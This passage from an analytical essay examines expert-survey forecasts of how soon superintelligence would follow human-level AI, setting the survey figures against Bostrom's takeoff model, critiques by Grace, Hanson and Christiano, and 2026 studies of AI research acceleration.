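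The takeoff question combines these two ways of thinking, since it starts with all tasks and ends with all professions. Taken at face value, the forecasts mean that machines would need 69 years after HLMI just to become better and cheaper than people in every occupation. Yet the median respondent to the takeoff question gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better or vastly cheaper in every profession within thirty years. Different people gave these answers, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the sample has no single consistent picture of what follows HLMI. The 60% is best treated as a rough indication, since another wording could have produced a quite different figure.

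### Questions that start from AI research

Two newer studies focus on the automation of AI research rather than on machines matching people at most jobs. For one of them, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). The participants were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. They estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

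*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, gives results from what is evidently the same pilot. The forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed, making as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. It rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month, so they still considered such a speedup unlikely.

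With 8 people in one group and 10 in the other, one or two different participants could have changed these medians considerably. The experts' 20% happens to equal ESPAI's median for a tenfold speed-up in general technological progress within two years of HLMI, but the two figures are hardly comparable. The pilot's threshold is a threefold speed-up, and only in AI progress. Its scenarios could also occur long before HLMI, since an AI that does excellent research may still be unable to wire a house. The pilot also concerns the pace of progress, whereas the takeoff question concerns a level of ability. Six years of progress in two could produce superintelligence or fall far short of it, depending on how much progress was still needed.

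Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025 for the other study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The participants described three stages. First, AI tools make researchers faster, although human oversight still limits the pace. Then AI handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction. Finally, it carries out whole research cycles independently. One participant expected to code five times as fast with tools like the coding assistant Claude Code.

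The interview participants were generally willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, even when they disliked the term. They differed widely on when and how quickly it would happen. The 299 ESPAI respondents who judged a similar argument in 2023 were less receptive to it. But interviews about automating AI research may attract people who already take the idea seriously, and people can be willing to speculate about an intelligence explosion without believing it will happen.

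Many interview participants expected the leading AI companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, which raises a difficulty that the 2012–13 question did not address. In that case, HLMI could exist for some time before outsiders knew about it, and part of the two years after its arrival might pass before most experts knew it had arrived. The interviews do not provide a probability that can be compared with the 10% and the 75%.

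## What the answers say about a fast or slow takeoff

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The survey's two-year mark falls in the moderate range and its thirty-year mark in the slow one.

"Within two years" therefore covers every fast takeoff and the quicker moderate ones. Müller and Bostrom remarked that experts "allocate a low probability for a fast takeoff". They were right, because someone who gave 10% to the whole two years can't have given more than 10% to the first few days. But the question didn't distinguish days from months, so a respondent who feared an overnight jump and one who imagined eighteen months of hard engineering could both have picked 10%.

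Bostrom's takeoff also ends at a higher level of capability than the survey's. In *Superintelligence 6*'s description of his model, a machine first becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and the takeoff ends only when it later reaches "strong superintelligence". A respondent's probability for a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense should therefore be lower still.

### Whether the first years get extra weight

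Treated as a rough distribution, the pooled medians give a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within two years of human-level AI, 65% that it arrives in the next 28, and 25% that it arrives later or never. That is 5 percentage points a year at first and about 2.3 a year afterwards, which looks like a tilt towards a quick takeoff. But some tilt would appear even if superintelligence, while it had yet to arrive, were equally likely to do so each year, because the chance that it had already arrived would keep growing.

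A better comparison is with a forecast that has exactly this constant yearly chance. Müller and Bostrom did not make the comparison, but their published figures are enough for it. At a constant rate λ, the probability that superintelligence has arrived within t years of HLMI is

1 − e^(−λt).

For this probability to equal 75% at thirty years, λ must be ln(4)/30, or about 4.6% a year. The same rate gives 8.8% within two years, compared with the median answer of 10%. The table repeats the calculation for each group and for the overall means.

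| Answers | Within 30 years | Within 2 years, at a constant rate | Within 2 years, as answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, median | 75% | 8.8% | 10% |
| PT-AI, median | 60% | 5.9% | 10% |
| AGI, median | 90% | 14% | 15% |
| EETN, median | 55% | 5.2% | 5% |
| TOP100, median | 50% | 4.5% | 5% |
| All, mean | 62% | 6.2% | 19% |

Most of the medians are close to the constant-rate figure, but those from PT-AI and ESPAI are higher. The ESPAI median was 10% in all three rounds, while the constant rate implies 4.5% to 5.9%. These gaps are hard to interpret because 5% and 10% are neighbouring round numbers.

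The typical answer therefore gives the first years after HLMI only a little more probability than a constant yearly chance would. Under a constant chance, superintelligence would be as likely to arrive in the twentieth year as in the first, if it had not arrived already. At 4.6% a year, the chance that it has arrived is about 0.09% after one week and reaches 50% after 15 years. Someone who expected HLMI to set off an intelligence explosion would have put far more probability on the first few years.

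The mean two-year answer was 19%, well above the 6.2% implied by a constant rate and the thirty-year mean of 62%. Disagreement among the respondents accounts for part of this gap. For example, four equal groups answering 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% for thirty years would have a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of about 35 points, like the real answers. If each group assumed its own constant rate, the two-year answers would average about 11%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 24 points in the survey. Such disagreement therefore explains less than half of the gap. The rest probably came from a minority who expected a rapid jump, which the medians don't show.

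This is only a rough test. The median probabilities for two years and thirty years may come from different respondents, so the pair may not match any one person's beliefs. Two points are also too few to determine how the probability changes over time.

### Bostrom's argument for a quick takeoff

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. His argument starts from a ratio:

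rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. Doubling the effort doubles the pace of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same, and the pace halves if each gain takes twice as much effort.

Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once machines reached human level, because success would attract money and people. At some point the system would pass what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its improvement. Write I for the system's intelligence and R for its recalcitrance, and suppose that after the crossover the effort is proportional to I. Then, with c as a constant,

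dI/dt = cI / R.

If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If R falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year, without an explosion.

Much therefore depends on recalcitrance, and Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low. A project could buy much more hardware. A machine that could read could learn from the whole internet. Researchers might also find the one key insight they were missing when everything else was already in place.

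Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book and later led ESPAI, thought this case was weak. In her comments under *Superintelligence 6*, she argued that developers would probably have used up the easy gains before reaching human level. A machine would have read most of the internet while still learning to read well, and if extra hardware was cheap and useful, the project would already have bought it. She also doubted that extra funding has a predictable effect. In renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of progress.

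Grace used Google to show how far away the crossover might be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 0.05% faster. That speedup would approach 10% only if Google's products helped with nearly everything its employees did. By this reasoning, an AI that writes excellent code would be well short of the crossover if writing code were a small part of AI research.

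The writer Kevin Kelly had a different objection, that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. For example, a machine that designs a thousand drug trials in an afternoon still has to wait to see how the patients respond.

### Why a slow takeoff could still have a short gap

The economist Robin Hanson argued against a fast takeoff in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, since any project depends on improvements that many others make. He also asked why the argument for an intelligence explosion does not apply to other tools that help people build better tools. His example was the set of rapidly self-improving computer tools planned by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart.

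The takeoff question is relevant to only part of Hanson's argument, because it doesn't cover who builds the superintelligence. If thousands of firms improved their machines together and reached superintelligence eighteen months after HLMI, it would have arrived within the question's two years, even though no single project had outgrown the rest. A respondent could therefore have agreed with Hanson about single projects and still given a high probability of superintelligence within two years.

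Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), but he defined it by economic growth. A takeoff is slow in his sense if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even his slow takeoff would be abrupt by ordinary standards.

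Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. Someone will build a less powerful AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and because so many competitors are looking for a profit, the earlier AI will already be changing the economy. The usual counterexample is human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could build cities. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting apes for science or technology, so large possible gains in those abilities could go unrealized for a long time. AI developers are trying to produce useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook such gains.

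All this is compatible with superintelligence arriving very soon after HLMI. In Christiano's picture, accounting software that is worse than a typical accountant but far cheaper takes over much of the bookkeeping years before any machine matches typical people in most professions. Similar software speeds up research, including AI research, so progress is already extremely fast by the time HLMI exists, and superintelligence might follow within a year.

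Christiano would call this a slow takeoff because much of the change came before HLMI. The survey covers only the time after HLMI, so it would record a gap of one year. It therefore doesn't measure takeoff speed in his sense, and a respondent who gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI might still have expected what he calls a slow takeoff.

### How much the experts' opinion should count

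In chapter 1 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom printed the takeoff answers in a small table that gave the combined figure of 75% and TOP100's 50%, but left out the AGI group's 90%. He wrote that he thought superintelligence was more likely to arrive relatively soon after HLMI than the respondents did, for reasons he explained later in the book. He also thought their answers gave too little probability to late dates for HLMI itself.

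Bostrom warned that small samples, selection bias and the unreliability of subjective opinion ruled out any strong conclusion. He drew only the weak conclusion that superintelligence might perhaps follow HLMI fairly soon, and that the subject deserved a closer look. His argument in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* does not use the 75% as a premise. The experts answered the survey before the book came out, so their answers can't be read as a judgment of that chapter.

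Grace's doubts about the experts suggest that Bostrom might have been entitled to prefer his own judgement. In the comments under *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, she compared AI researchers with bakers and expected someone with a background in forecasting to make better predictions. She also mentioned a complaint about the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Nearly everyone there was an expert on the DNA research, but many of the questions were about how an accidentally created disease might spread, which is a matter for epidemiologists. Another participant objected that nobody seems to be good at predicting this kind of thing, and that an outsider would also have the disadvantage of not knowing the subject.

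Her point applies more strongly to the takeoff question than to the date of HLMI. Estimating the time between HLMI and superintelligence requires knowing how much faster research goes when far more researchers work on it, how long experiments take, and how investors and governments react. These are largely questions about economics and politics, and few of the respondents worked on them.

AI researchers know well how their own area has developed. In a small survey, Hanson asked them how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered in the past twenty years. An answer of 5% was common, and most people saw no particular acceleration. As *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* points out, such answers imply that human-level ability is about two centuries away, far later than the dates researchers give when surveyed. Hanson's question was about progress towards HLMI, so it can't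 correct the 75%. But the answers suggest that researchers' forecasts are only loosely connected to what they know from experience.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against a fast takeoff but also finds Bostrom's appeal to surveys of AI researchers unpersuasive. It argues that such predictions have a poor record and that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert in extrapolation.

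The medians still deserve some weight. If Bostrom's argument were obviously right, we would expect more of the people who build AI to have given a high probability to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. But a good estimate of how recalcitrance behaves would be much better evidence than a median, and the respondents had no such estimate.

### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, researchers had begun to estimate it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They model the quality of AI software, A, as growing at the rate

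dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, E^λ is the optimisation power and A^(β−1) is the recalcitrance.

Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E is proportional to A in the model. The growth rate of A then increases over time if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, progress gradually fades. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

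With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The estimate could easily be wrong. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The historical data come from years in which computing power was also growing quickly, so hardware may account for some of the progress attributed to research labour. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the leading models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger one, but that newer systems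 are probably getting close.

The 17 months can't be compared directly with the survey's two years. They start when AI does all AI research, which Chan and colleagues think may well happen before machines can do most other work. They end when progress reaches a certain pace, and by then the software is about 500 times better on the model's scale. Nobody knows whether such software would greatly surpass the best surgeons and accountants.

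The respondents of 2012–13 also had to imagine whether AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a measurement from inside a leading company, where METR staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of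 it over the next year.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

METR's figure doesn't estimate the gap after HLMI, because METR measured the pace of research when AI systems still failed at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. The figure fits Christiano's expectation that much of the speed-up comes early, and it makes a gap of decades somewhat harder to believe, since HLMI would arrive in a field already moving faster. But to greatly surpass people in most professions, AI would also have to improve at work where feedback is slow or expensive, and we can infer little about how long that would take from a faster pace on well-specified tasks.
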